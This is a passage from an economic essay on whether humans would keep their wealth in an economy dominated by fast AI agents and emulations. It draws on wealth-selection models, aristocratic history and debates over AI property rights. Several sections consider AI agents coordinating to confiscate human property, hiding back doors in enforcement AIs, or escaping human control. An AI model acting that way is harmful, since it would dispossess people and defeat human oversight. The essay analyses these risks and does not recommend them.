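Millidge argues that even a small leak eventually destroys the original owners' position. If 1% of the value leaks to agents in each round of growth, the human share shrinks geometrically, and faster growth shortens the rounds. The result depends on whether the 1% applies to all wealth or only to newly created wealth.

Let each round be one doubling of the economy, and suppose that agents and humans earn the same return and that nothing flows back. If humans lose 1% of all their wealth in each doubling, their share is multiplied by 0.99 each time and halves after

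ln 2 / (−ln 0.99) ≈ 69 doublings.

If people lose only 1% of their new wealth, 100 grows to 199 instead of 200. Each doubling of total wealth then multiplies their share by 0.995, so the share takes about 138 doublings to halve. The table also shows two larger losses.

| Lost to agents in each doubling | Doublings until the human share halves | Time if the economy doubles every month | Time if it doubles every 15 years |
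|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all human wealth | 69 | 5.7 years | 1,035 years |
| 1% of new human wealth | 138 | 11.5 years | 2,070 years |
| 10% of new human wealth | 13.5 | 1.1 years | 203 years |
| 50% of new human wealth | 2.4 | 2.4 months | 36 years |

At roughly the present pace of growth, a 1% leak per doubling would take a thousand years or more to halve the human share. At Hanson's pace, it could take less time than a child takes to grow up. But halving the share would take at least 69 doublings, which would make the economy about 590 billion billion times its original size, and growth would probably run into physical limits long before then. After 20 doublings, when the economy would be about a million times its original size, humans would still own 82% of everything if they lost 1% of all their wealth at each doubling, and 90% if they lost 1% of only their new wealth.

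A 1% leak therefore does little to show that humans would be dispossessed. The leak would have to be much larger. Millidge thinks it would be, because established owners today probably capture less than half of the value that growth creates. That figure is a guess, and it describes wealth passing to other humans. If it also applied to agents, ten doublings would leave humans with less than 6% of an economy 1,024 times as large. Wealth could also pass from agents to humans. If each group lost 1% of all its wealth to the other in each doubling, the human share would settle at 50%.

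Humans who ended up with less than 6% would still be about 58 times as rich as when they started. Millidge expects most people to live far better than they do now, even as their share shrinks towards zero. Whether they'd be 58 times better off depends on whether the supply of what they need grows too. Robots can make more clothes and medicines, but not more land on Earth. If the price of land rose in step with the world's total wealth, 58 times as much money would buy less than 6% as much land as before. The same would apply to energy if its supply grew more slowly than the economy, and Millidge lists being priced out of energy among the threats to human survival.

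### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is the decline of Europe's landowners. Before industrialisation, they owned most of the capital and controlled the government. Industry needed enormous investment, so they seemed well placed to profit from it. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor or irrelevant, and in many countries this happened without violence.

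British probate records, which value what people owned at death, can be used to check part of this. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) examined the records of hereditary peers and found that their wealth began to decline only after the First World War. Falling farmland prices didn't explain the decline, although earlier historians had blamed the agricultural depression of the 1870s. An article about the research in The Conversation puts the peers' mean wealth, in today's money, at over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century and about £5 million later.

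The timing fits Millidge's argument poorly, because Britain had been industrialising for well over a century before the peers' fortunes shrank. If industrialists had overtaken the peers by owning better assets, the peers should also have fallen behind other rich people, but Bond and Morton found that they declined along with the rich in general. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20% by the early 1980s. In 1920 the government raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20% to 40%, and it later rose to 80%. Some of the recorded fall in the peers' fortunes reflects wealth they hid from the tax rather than lost.

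The probate records have gaps. They start in 1858, too late to show what the early factories did to landowners, and the study leaves out family land held under legal settlements. Newly rich families also received peerages, which would hide some of the displacement that Millidge describes. But as far as they go, the records show that owners can survive a change in the form of capital by moving into new assets, and that they can lose much of their wealth once they no longer control the government. The peers also became poorer in absolute terms, which Millidge doesn't expect to happen to humans. His analogy supports fears about taxation and confiscation more than it supports his theory of leakage.

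### Whether a digital agent can own anything

The industrialists who competed with the landed families could legally own factories, borrow in their own names and leave their money to their children. An AI agent has none of these rights and is itself property, so if it earns $200,000 more than its lenders expected, its owner keeps the money and humans still own all the wealth. Leakage in Millidge's sense therefore requires agents that can keep what they earn.

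Emulations could probably do this sooner than AI agents, since Hanson expects emulations to earn wages. Competition would leave most of them little to save, but an emulation with a rare skill and the right to quit could invest her surplus as long as nobody matched her skill.

Mowshowitz argues that AI agents will find it hard to do business if the law forbids them to own property, and will end up owning everything if it allows them to. The first claim is less convincing, because an employee can sign contracts and spend a company's money without owning any of it, and an agent could act for a human owner in the same way. The second is plausible over a long enough period if agents save and invest better than people do, but how long it takes depends on what share of their capital people lose to agents each year.

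Millidge's own conclusions also weaken his claim that dilution would happen by default. He writes that there is little direct economic incentive to build independent agents, since customers want agents that follow instructions. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from firms that gradually give their agents more autonomy because it is profitable. He thinks that to keep control, humans must prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own expenses from emerging. He considers agents with short, limited tasks relatively safe.

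Forbidding agents to own property might not be enough, because an agent can control wealth that legally belongs to somebody else. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to family trusts and charitable foundations that commit to spending slowly, and they note that AI agents may be much easier to bind to a fixed policy than people. Suppose a billionaire leaves her fortune to a trust, appoints an AI to run it and instructs it to reinvest nearly everything for a thousand years. No agent would own any of the fortune, and official statistics would count all of it as human wealth. But her descendants couldn't spend it or decide how to invest it, and the AI would choose which firms and other agents received the money.

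## How saving, spending and risk-taking decide who holds the wealth

A trust that reinvests nearly everything for a thousand years will gain wealth share over owners who earn the same return but spend more. In the 1950s, Milton Friedman and other Chicago economists argued similarly that a firm that behaves profitably gains the resources to expand, while one that doesn't will shrink unless somebody keeps putting money in. Owners face this competition too, because money they spend on a concert, a garden or a charity is no longer invested. When an owner spends money on something she values for its own sake, she therefore reduces her share of wealth.

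Firms that do what is best for their owners may not be the ones that last. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which firms face uncertainty and try to maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. These firms almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

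The clerk who lives on $50,000 invested at 30% spends the whole $15,000 return every year, so her wealth doesn't grow. Every 2.6 years, it halves relative to the wealth of an owner who reinvests everything. If she has $300,000, the same $15,000 takes 5% of her wealth in the first year and a smaller percentage every year after that. If she never raises her spending, she will always have at least five-sixths of what she would have had by spending nothing. With this much wealth, her share keeps falling only if her spending keeps rising with her wealth.

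### Why the most patient household ends up with the capital

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, β. A household with a β of 0.95 values a given satisfaction next year at 95% of what it would be worth today. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied an economy in which households have different discount factors. In the long run, household i adds to its capital only if

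β_i · (1 + r) > 1

where β_i is the household's discount factor and r is the yearly return on capital after wear and tear. A household with a β of 0.95 stops saving when the return falls to 5.3%, but one with a β of 0.97 carries on until it reaches 3.1%. As capital accumulates, its return falls. Between 5.3% and 3.1%, the less patient household runs down its capital while the more patient one adds to its own, until the patient household owns everything and the other lives on its wages.

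The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey had conjectured this outcome in 1928. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved it for a version of his original model in which households can't borrow. Whatever the starting distribution, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

Becker's impatient households can fall back on wages, but in an economy run by digital minds, people whose work no longer sells could not. The return on capital might also stay high, because machines would no longer need scarce workers to operate them. Hayashi describes how, if the return never falls, some households' wealth shrinks to nothing or to subsistence while other households' wealth grows without limit. At a constant 30% return, anyone who values next year at more than 77% of this year (a β above 0.77) gets richer. The less patient of these households still lose share to the more patient, but they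 don't become poor.

Less patient households may also keep some of the capital if new households keep arriving. Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy in which capital can substitute for labour and new households enter with no wealth (*Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*). In their model, either the most patient households own all the capital or others hold some too. This does little to help people without jobs, since a household that enters with nothing presumably has to build up its first savings from wages.

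### How long a thrifty minority takes to catch up

Suppose human owners hold 99% of all wealth and independent digital funds hold 1%. Both earn 30% a year. People spend 5% of the wealth they held at the start of the year, and the funds spend 1%. Human wealth is then multiplied by 1.25 each year and the funds' wealth by 1.29. The funds draw level after

ln 99 / ln(1.29 / 1.25) ≈ 146 years.

In this example, people spend a sixth of their income and the funds spend a thirtieth. The table shows what happens at other returns if both sides keep spending the same percentages of their wealth, and if they keep spending the same fractions of their income.

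| Yearly return | Years to parity if people spend 5% of wealth and funds 1% | Years to parity if people spend a sixth of income and funds a thirtieth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 117 | 720 |
| 30% | 146 | 146 |
| 300% | 456 | 42 |

Faster growth makes people lose their share of wealth sooner only if they respond by spending more, as they do in the right-hand column. If they keep spending 5% of the wealth they held in January, then at a return of 300% that is a trivial part of what they have by December, so the difference in spending rates between the two sides hardly matters and parity comes later. Some of this delay comes from basing spending on January wealth. If the two sides instead spend 5% and 1% of what they hold after the year's return has come in, parity takes 111 years at any return.

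No economy could grow at 30% for 146 years, since people's wealth alone would by then have grown about 140 trillion times over. Growth would have to slow, and the same rate of spending would then do more damage. If people with 99% of the wealth kept spending 5% of it a year when the return was only 2%, the funds would catch up in about 114 years. Because people would be spending more than their return, they would by then have only 3% of the wealth they began with, whereas at 30% they would still get richer as their share fell.

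### How much to risk

An owner can also lose share by taking too much risk or too little. Suppose she can bet repeatedly on a coin that she knows will come up heads 60% of the time, and each winning bet doubles her stake. She maximises her expected wealth by betting everything each time, but the first tails ruins her. The Kelly rule tells her to stake the fraction that maximises the expected growth rate of her wealth:

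f = p − (1 − p) / b

where f is the fraction she stakes, p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked if she wins. Here p is 0.6 and b is 1, so she should stake 20%. After 100 bets with the usual 60 wins, she would have about 7.5 times her original wealth. If she had staked 10% each time, she would have 4.5 times, and if she had staked 40%, she would have lost about a fifth of her money despite the favourable odds.

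Trammell and Patel apply the rule to a whole economy. Suppose everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, and some people invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends. Over time, the probability that those people own at least 99% of all wealth, or any other share below 100%, approaches 1. They add that the rule isn't the best way to invest in any other sense. Somebody who would hate to lose a fifth of her savings has good reason to bet less than the rule recommends, but doing so reduces her share of the wealth in the long run.

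If every member of a finite group eventually sees their share of wealth go to zero, the group's share does too. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that traders who take excessive risks could survive as a group even if most of them are ruined, because a few will get very lucky. Blume and Easley reply that this argument depends on an infinite number of traders.

### Betting against better forecasters

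Unlike the fixed odds of a coin bet, the odds in a financial market depend on what other traders believe. Blume and Easley illustrate this with a market in which either event A or event B happens in each period. Traders can buy one security that pays $1 if A happens and another that pays $1 if B does. Each trader divides her savings between the two in proportion to how likely she thinks each event is. The price of each security is then the average of the probabilities traders give its event, weighted by their wealth.

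Suppose A and B are equally likely. Digital funds know this, but human owners think A has a 60% chance. If each side has half the wealth, the A security costs 55 cents. When A happens, the human share rises to 54.5%. When B happens, it falls to 44.4%. After one A and one B, in either order, it is 49%. The human share falls more when B happens than it rises when A happens, so it tends to shrink as the bets are repeated.

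Blume and Easley proved a more general version of this result in 2006, and Alvaro Sandroni had published a related one in 2000. In the simplest case, where the chance of each event stays the same from one period to the next, every trader has a survival index

s_i = ln β_i − Σ p_k · ln(p_k / q_k)

where β_i is trader i's discount factor, p_k is the true probability of event k, q_k is the probability she gives it, and Σ means adding up over all possible events. The sum is zero if her beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. A trader whose index is lower than somebody else's ends up with a share of consumption that approaches zero. As long as total output stays within fixed limits, her attitude to risk makes no difference to whether she survives.

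In the example, the human error lowers people's index by 0.0204 per period. If people are as patient as the funds and begin with 99% of the wealth, the funds hold as much wealth as people after about 225 periods. But patience can make up for bad judgement. If a period is a year, raising β from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.0412 to the index, about twice the reduction from the error. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) points out that a patient trader with mistaken beliefs can therefore take over the market, and prices will then stay wrong.

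The 225 periods would last 225 years if traders made one independent bet a year, but less than eight months if fast digital minds created a new one every day. In a market of fast minds, traders could therefore lose wealth through bad judgement much more quickly than through spending, which accumulates only with calendar time.

People don't have to bet on their own opinions, though. If human owners in the example took the market price as their estimate, they would neither gain nor lose share of wealth from the bets. Massari, in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, shows that traders who learn naively from prices become more accurate, and that prices can then be more accurate than the best-informed trader. Buying an index fund is a practical way to defer to the market, but it doesn't protect owners' share of wealth against growth in firms the fund can't buy.

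### When the better forecaster loses

The survival theorem assumes complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event. When some bets are impossible, a trader with correct beliefs may lose to an optimist. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders own a single asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, but the other believes the asset triples their money. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and nobody can sell him a bet that would expose his mistake. The accurate trader's share of their joint wealth falls from 50% in period 1 to 2.5% in period 10. In a more complicated version where such bets exist, the optimist's share shrinks toward zero instead.

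*Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices* explains that poorly informed traders can survive in incomplete markets because better-informed traders lack the securities to exploit them. Real markets are incomplete, which gives human owners some protection. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, examine whether borrowing limits, transaction costs or a smaller choice of securities could leave people better off when they disagree about the odds. Digital traders that can design and price new securities cheaply would reduce this protection, unless the law restricted what they could sell.

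Growth also changes who survives. Blume and Easley show that if total output grows at a rate g, the survival index becomes

s_i + δ_i · g

where δ_i describes how quickly trader i loses interest in consuming more. The lower δ_i is, the faster her interest fades. Suppose people have a δ of −1 and digital funds a δ of 0. At 2% growth this gives the funds an advantage of 0.02, half as much as they would get from having a β of 0.99 against people's 0.95. At 30% growth it gives them 0.26. People who expect to be much richer next year see little point in saving, so they spend more now. The right-hand column of the table is therefore a realistic worry even if people don't become any less patient.

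Selection among human investors appears to be slow. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models a growing economy and finds that investors with mistaken beliefs about growth can't survive in the long run if everyone has the same preferences. But with realistic numbers in the model, this selection is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate the market. So differences in how human and digital owners want to spend may matter more than which of them forecasts better.

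### If digital owners earn higher returns

A lasting advantage in returns would matter more than the difference in spending. If people and funds both spent 5% of their wealth each year, but the funds earned 40% against people's 30%, the funds would grow from 1% of all wealth to half in about 60 years. If the funds also spent only 1%, it would take 43 years.

A temporary advantage has a much smaller effect. Ten years at 40% instead of 30% would raise the funds' share from 1% to about 2%. Trammell and Patel expect some investors to begin with private knowledge that earns them extra returns, but think its value will fade as the world changes. They compare such investors to the Knights Templar, who were big investors in their day but would be unlikely to make the best use of an AI now.

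Human owners can also hire digital advisers. If the advice is as good as what the funds use, people earn the same return minus the fee, and an annual fee of 1% of wealth has the same effect on their share as spending another 1%. People would still have to decide how much to spend, and that spending would still reduce their wealth, however good the investment advice.

### Who would inherit the earth

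Trammell and Patel argue that if governments did not redistribute wealth, the people who would "inherit the earth" would be those who start out richest, are most patient or at least save a lot, follow the Kelly rule most closely when investing, and are most willing and able to commit to continuing. Trammell and Patel have human owners in mind, but an independent digital fund could meet every condition except the first. The examples above suggest that starting out richest gives humans a lead of decades or centuries, depending on how they spend.

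Trammell and Patel expect families to put more effort into restricting how their heirs can use inherited wealth, because lost wealth would be so hard to recover. Family fortunes today tend not to last, partly because someone eventually squanders them, but the heirs can still work and save, as can people who never had a fortune. Without wages, a family that spends half its capital in one generation halves its share of total wealth for good, unless it later saves more or invests better than others.

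Parents now have another reason to encourage thrift. In *Patience Capital and the Demise of the Aristocracy*, Doepke and Zilibotti (2005) model parents who choose an occupation and invest in their children's patience. The two choices reinforce each other, because patience is worth most in occupations where income rises steeply over a career. If careers disappeared, so would this reason for teaching patience, and families might rely on legal restrictions instead.

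Several such restrictions already exist. A donor can irrevocably give money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution, which Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* discusses as a way for philanthropists to bind their future selves. American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, but one that earned 30% would still grow by 25%. Family trusts can restrain heirs in a similar way. But Kades (2019), in *Of Piketty and Perpetuities*, warns that perpetual trusts, which the law only recently began to allow, could create a nobility of families with ever-growing inherited wealth, and he argues for restricting them by law. One to two centuries ago, most Western countries abolished the fee tail, an older device that kept an estate within a family.

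## Whether property law would protect slow human owners

However well people saved and invested, they could lose their wealth if the courts stopped recognising their ownership. In an economy of fast digital minds, software would probably run the banks, the registries of ownership and much of the legal system. People who owned a great deal but produced nothing would depend on the restraint of minds that did not need their work. Hanson hopes these owners would be safe anyway, because the digital minds would need the same laws to deal with one another.

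### Hanson's argument for a shared law

In *The Age of Em*, trillions of emulations hire, lend to and rent hardware from one another. Most are strangers, so they need courts that enforce contracts and banks that honour deposits. Humans hold their land, shares and bonds under the same rules. If a government cancelled the human claims, every other owner would see that it could cancel theirs. According to Slate Star Codex's summary of the book, rich emulations would therefore hesitate to support confiscation in case it spread to them.

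Humans would also have allies in retired emulations that have slowed themselves down to make their savings last longer, because they would want secure property as much as humans do. Hanson thinks these retirees might win political power out of proportion to their numbers, as members of AARP, the American association for older people, may today.

He had made a more general case in 2009, in *Prefer Law to Values* on Overcoming Bias. Most of his students had told him they wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and of low status, and two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point. He argued that someone who has to move to another country wants neighbours who will trade with her and won't rob her. She doesn't look for stupid or sickly ones, or choose by how the locals answer a survey about values. In his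 view, while robots are about as capable as humans, humans should want law-abiding robots that make productive partners. Once robots are far more capable, humans are like a retiree choosing where to live, who has no skills to sell and mainly needs the locals to respect her savings.

Hanson's conclusion depends on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with humans. A separate law for human property would protect it much less, however generous its terms, because robots could repeal that law without affecting their own rights. One reader asked why engineers who could make robots obey the law couldn't also give them other good values. They might, but a shared law could protect people even if some engineers failed, because a robot that cares nothing for people may still leave their property alone if other robots punish thieves.

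### What digital owners would gain and lose

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

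Guive Assadi's evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and eliminated private trade between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), he said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for all of this.

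How much fear it takes to deter a confiscation depends on how much there is to take. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and digital owners would divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each owner's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − h). If the precedent also creates a chance q that the owner will later lose everything, its expected wealth rises only if

(1 − q) / (1 − h) > 1, which means q < h.

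A digital owner that cares only about its average result gains from confiscation if the added risk to itself is smaller than the human share of wealth. If humans hold 6%, an added risk of 7% is enough to deter it. If they hold 90%, the added risk would have to exceed 90%, so almost nothing would deter it. A fall in output has the same effect as added risk, so if confiscation permanently cut the value of everything by 20%, the owner would gain only if humans held more than 20%. A smaller risk would deter owners who dislike risk.

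By this calculation, humans are most tempting to rob when they own most of the wealth. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes that if humans don't lose their wealth fast enough, AIs may coordinate to take it while respecting one another's property. He says this has commonly happened to groups that had little power but a large share of the wealth. Early on, though, humans would presumably still control armies and governments, so the dangerous period would come if they lost that control while they were still rich.

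The calculation also assumes that whoever decides whether to take human property has property to lose. Hanson expects most emulations to earn little more than their running cost. An emulation without savings would gain from dividing up human wealth and risk almost nothing, so human owners would need the rich emulations to have more power than the more numerous poor ones.

Present AI agents own nothing. Assadi proposes that agents with lasting goals should have the right to earn wages, hold property and make contracts, which would give them a stake in the system. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a related proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that present law probably traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though both would lose heavily in the conflict. If AIs could make contracts,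 own property and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small deals, and the prospect of future deals would give each a reason to keep the peace.

The drawback of these rights is that agents that keep their earnings can gradually dilute the human share. Filan asked why anybody would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi suggested that developers could train the AI to hand over its wages, or that the law could give developers a stake of less than 100%. Filan replied that if developers can train an agent to give away its pay, they can probably train it to do whatever else they want, in which case humans hardly need it to respect property. Assadi largely agrees about the first agents, but he expects the values of later ones to drift and wants property law to protect people when that happens.

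### When property rights last between unequal parties

The strong are most likely to respect the property of the weak if power may shift unpredictably, if both sides gain from trade and investment, and if nobody can easily single out one group. These conditions might well hold among digital minds, but they hold much less clearly between digital minds and humans.

Two firms or two countries can each imagine being the weaker one in twenty years, so both benefit from rules that protect the weak. But once digital minds have overtaken humans, they have little reason to expect humans to regain the lead, so this argument gives them little reason to protect humans. Assadi answers that agents should fear their own successors. In his example, there are weak A agents, better B agents and excellent C agents. The A agents still earn wages, but one day they will be obsolete and live off their savings,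 as humans do. They therefore have good reason to oppose a rule that lets others take property from those who are no longer useful.

The weakness in this answer is that restraint by the A agents today doesn't bind the C agents later. The C agents will follow the precedent only if they fear more capable successors. Filan pointed out that AI progress might one day run out. An agent that knew it belonged to the last generation would have no successors to fear, and the generation before it, foreseeing this, would have less reason to set a good example. Assadi replied that social conditions and fashions would keep changing and making some agents obsolete. In theory, the precedent may hold as long as no generation can be sure it is the last.

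Gains from trade also protect humans only indirectly. Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein's proposal assumes AIs will want to hire people, for instance to maintain data centres. Once human work has no value, humans can offer only the use of their land and machines, which would be just as productive under new owners. AIs that confiscated this property would lose no valuable trade with humans, but they might disrupt trade among themselves.

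Filan and Assadi discussed a case in which the best agents do 60% of the work, weaker agents do 40% and humans do none. If the best agents dispossess humans, the weaker ones may refuse to work for the same wages. But Filan observed that the best agents could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, whereas an American army that conquered Alaska couldn't quickly turn it into more Americans. Assadi thinks the weaker agents could threaten to wreck their own hardware first, and that simple, repetitive work will always call for small models. He agreed that it is an open question how easy it will be to destroy valuable computers.

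### Whether digital agents could exclude only humans

Filan's main objection is that agents could draw an obvious line by dispossessing everybody who does no useful work, and nobody else. An agent that still does some would have little reason to worry. A line between biological humans and software would be even easier to apply.

Past governments have often dispossessed one group without frightening the rest. Between 1536 and 1541, Henry VIII closed roughly 800 English religious houses and took their land. This didn't scare other English landowners into giving up farming. Henry sold much of the land to nobles and gentry, who had a strong interest in defending their ownership. When his daughter Mary restored Catholicism, the buyers kept most of the land.

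The removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s is a harder case for Hanson's argument, because they shared some law with the people who took their land. They had treaties with the federal government, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. The government removed them anyway. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes then trusted American offers less and the Indian wars became more expensive. But it was mostly other Indians who learned to distrust the government, and white landowners went on buying and planting land.

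Assadi regards the colonisation of Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. He infers that the danger is greatest when a sharply distinct and much stronger society suddenly meets a weaker one. By contrast, the British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948. If many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also contain humans, he argues, "AIs versus humans" will be only one of many possible divisions. This argument would be more reassuring if agents and humans owned shares in the same funds. Emulations would make the division even less clear, since anyone writing a rule against humans would have to decide whether a software copy of a living person counts as human.

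Filan also compared humans with animals, whose land people take without worrying about setting a precedent. Assadi replied that people can't make offers to ants. If they could, they might pay ants to clean the insides of pipes, an idea he took from the AI researcher Katja Grace. Filan said that humans might be equally unable to understand the deals that advanced AIs make. Assadi compared humans in that position to a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand how Amazon is organised, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. The comparison leaves out that the seller and Amazon both answer to courts that neither of them controls, and that the seller would be in more danger if Amazon appointed the judges.

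Agents might instead agree to rob only humans. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate perfectly. Even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have secrets to protect or can't bind their future selves. Agents could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Sharing their code wouldn't prove their intentions either, because neural networks are too opaque.

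However, excluding humans requires a believable promise that the confiscation will stop there, not perfect coordination. The better agents become at making such promises, the less they need to fear the precedent. A single dominant AI would have no other agents to reassure, and Assadi concedes that his argument fails in that case. He thinks one system might get that far ahead through a runaway improvement in AI software, which he gives a 5–10% chance. This is a personal estimate, based partly on the limited supply of chips and new data.

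### Losing property lawfully

Humans could also lose everything without anybody breaking the law or openly confiscating anything. Courts already enforce contracts that one party didn't understand, and companies already lobby for rules that favour them. Faster and cleverer agents could write such contracts and lobby for such rules on a much larger scale. An agent running at 1,000 times human speed could spend nearly three subjective years drafting a contract in a single day, which is as long as a person might take to read it.

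Rules that apply equally to everyone may still burden mainly humans. Suppose the clerk who lives on $15,000 a year owns a house on a plot that a data centre would rent for $200,000 a year, and the government starts taxing all land at 80% of its rental value. She owes $160,000 a year and has to sell, for much less than the plot would have sold for before the tax. A digital owner whose wealth is mostly in chips pays the same rate on its land but loses little of its wealth. It has no reason to fear that its own wealth will be taken next, so Hanson's argument gives it no reason to object.

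Shares are vulnerable too. If humans own all 100 shares of a company and its board pays AI managers with 900 new ones, the human stake falls to 10%, even though the humans still own their 100 shares. Shareholders today can usually limit this by voting, suing or selling, but only if they notice it in time.

England's enclosures show how far a legislature can go in this way. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure bills, which turned open fields and commons covering about a fifth of England into private holdings. Many cottagers who had grazed animals or gathered fuel on common land lost that access and got little or nothing in return. The economy didn't collapse, and the property of those who gained became more secure. Britain's landed families later lost much of their wealth through taxes that were also lawful.

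Humans could hire digital lawyers, and digital owners would want some protection against fraud themselves. But the law would tend to forbid only the tricks that work on digital owners. A digital owner that can see through a misleading contract in a second gains little from a ban on such contracts, so laws that applied equally to everyone would protect humans less against tricks that work only on them.

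### Thompson's objection

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, doubts that today's property law will survive. His *AI and the Human Condition*, published in January 2026, responds to Trammell and Patel's essay on capital. He finds it odd to imagine an AI that can do everything yet remains under human control and subject to property law "as commonly understood in 2025". He thinks humans losing control of such an AI is more realistic. If the world moves towards abundance, he expects people's shared understanding of property to change considerably. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, compares relying on human property rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

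Patel replies that the essay assumed property would survive and explored what would follow. That is a fair defence, since an argument about inequality among owners has to assume there are owners. But anyone deciding whether to rely on their savings can take little comfort from it.

Thompson considers AI that humans control and AI that nobody controls. Hanson's argument concerns a third possibility, where humans don't control the digital minds, but the minds are numerous and need law to restrain one another. Thompson's objection doesn't rule out this possibility. His prediction that ideas about property will change is harder to answer, because a shared law can change for everyone at once. The change might help most people. If voters decided that nobody should own a galaxy while others had nothing, the clerk without savings would be better off, and only large fortunes would be at risk.

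### How often owners have lost everything

Some property has lasted a very long time. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions that existed by 1520 and still do similar work in recognisable form, about 70 of them universities. His list leaves out the institutions that disappeared, including the English monasteries, which had owned more land than the colleges Henry VIII spared. Universities also remained useful to each new generation of rulers, who sent their sons there, while humans who only collected dividends would offer no such service.

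Companies usually disappear much sooner. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015) found that about half of the companies listed on American stock markets vanish within roughly ten years. Many of these merge with another company, which pays the shareholders, so a fortune can outlast the companies it was invested in. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that traces its origins to 578, lost its independence in 2006 because of debt, not confiscation.

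Family wealth has persisted less strongly. The economists Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti compared surnames in Florence's tax records from 1427 and 2011. They estimated that people whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than people whose surname ranked at the 10th. The gap in wealth was somewhat more than 10%. Some advantage therefore survived nearly six centuries of wars and changes of government, but most of the original gap had closed. Surname data can't separate the effect of inherited property from that of education or connections.

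Stock market history gives a rough rate of total confiscation. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton have followed 23 national markets since 1900. Communist revolutions cost shareholders everything in two of them, Russia in 1917 and China in 1949. That is about one total loss for every 1,300 years that a country's market existed, or 0.08% a year. The true rate was probably higher, because the 23 markets exclude countries such as Cuba and Hungary, where communist governments also took over private companies. Partial losses were far more common. In Germany, inflation had wiped out almost all the value of government bonds by the end of 1923.

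### Which clock the risk runs on

A risk of 0.1% a year is small enough for most people to ignore. But if the digital minds that might expropriate human owners run 1,000 times faster than humans, a year might mean a calendar year or one of their subjective years. Bostrom and Shulman's warning about expropriation depends on this difference. The chance of keeping one's property for one calendar year is

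0.999^n

where n is the number of years' worth of risk that fit into it.

| What the risk keeps pace with | Years of risk in one calendar year | Chance of still owning the property |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar | 1 | 99.9% |
| Growth, if the economy doubles monthly instead of every 15 years | 180 | 84% |
| Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 | 37% |

If expropriation strikes owners separately, the last column gives the fraction of holdings that remain safe. Hanson expects the em economy to last only one or two calendar years. After two years, the figure in the bottom row falls to 14%. If the risk depends on subjective time, total expropriation could happen only about once in 9,500 subjective years for people to have a 90% chance of avoiding it for even one calendar year.

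Subjective time is the right measure for risks that come mostly from thinking and talking. Fast minds can form a conspiracy, draft a law, find a gap in a contract or break into a bank's computers at their own speed. If the judges and lawyers were also digital, a court case that now takes six months could be over in less than five hours.

Wars and physical seizures take longer because somebody has to build and move the weapons. Their speed depends partly on how fast factories can produce things, so the middle row is a better guide, although fast minds could decide within seconds to use weapons they already had. Risks that depend on human beings, such as an election or a quarrel over an inheritance, develop in ordinary calendar time.

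Even for digital politics, multiplying the historical rate of upheaval by 1,000 may exaggerate the danger. Many past upheavals followed a failed harvest or the death of a ruler, and emulations don't starve or grow old. Nobody knows how long a political settlement among such minds would last in their subjective time, and it might also fail in ways that human settlements don't.

A confiscation can go no faster than its slowest step. Taking a farm involves physically removing its owner, while taking a share may require only a change to a database. Shares and similar assets, which would let humans keep up with a fast economy, are therefore the most exposed to seizure at digital speed. Land is somewhat safer from sudden seizure but can still be taxed.

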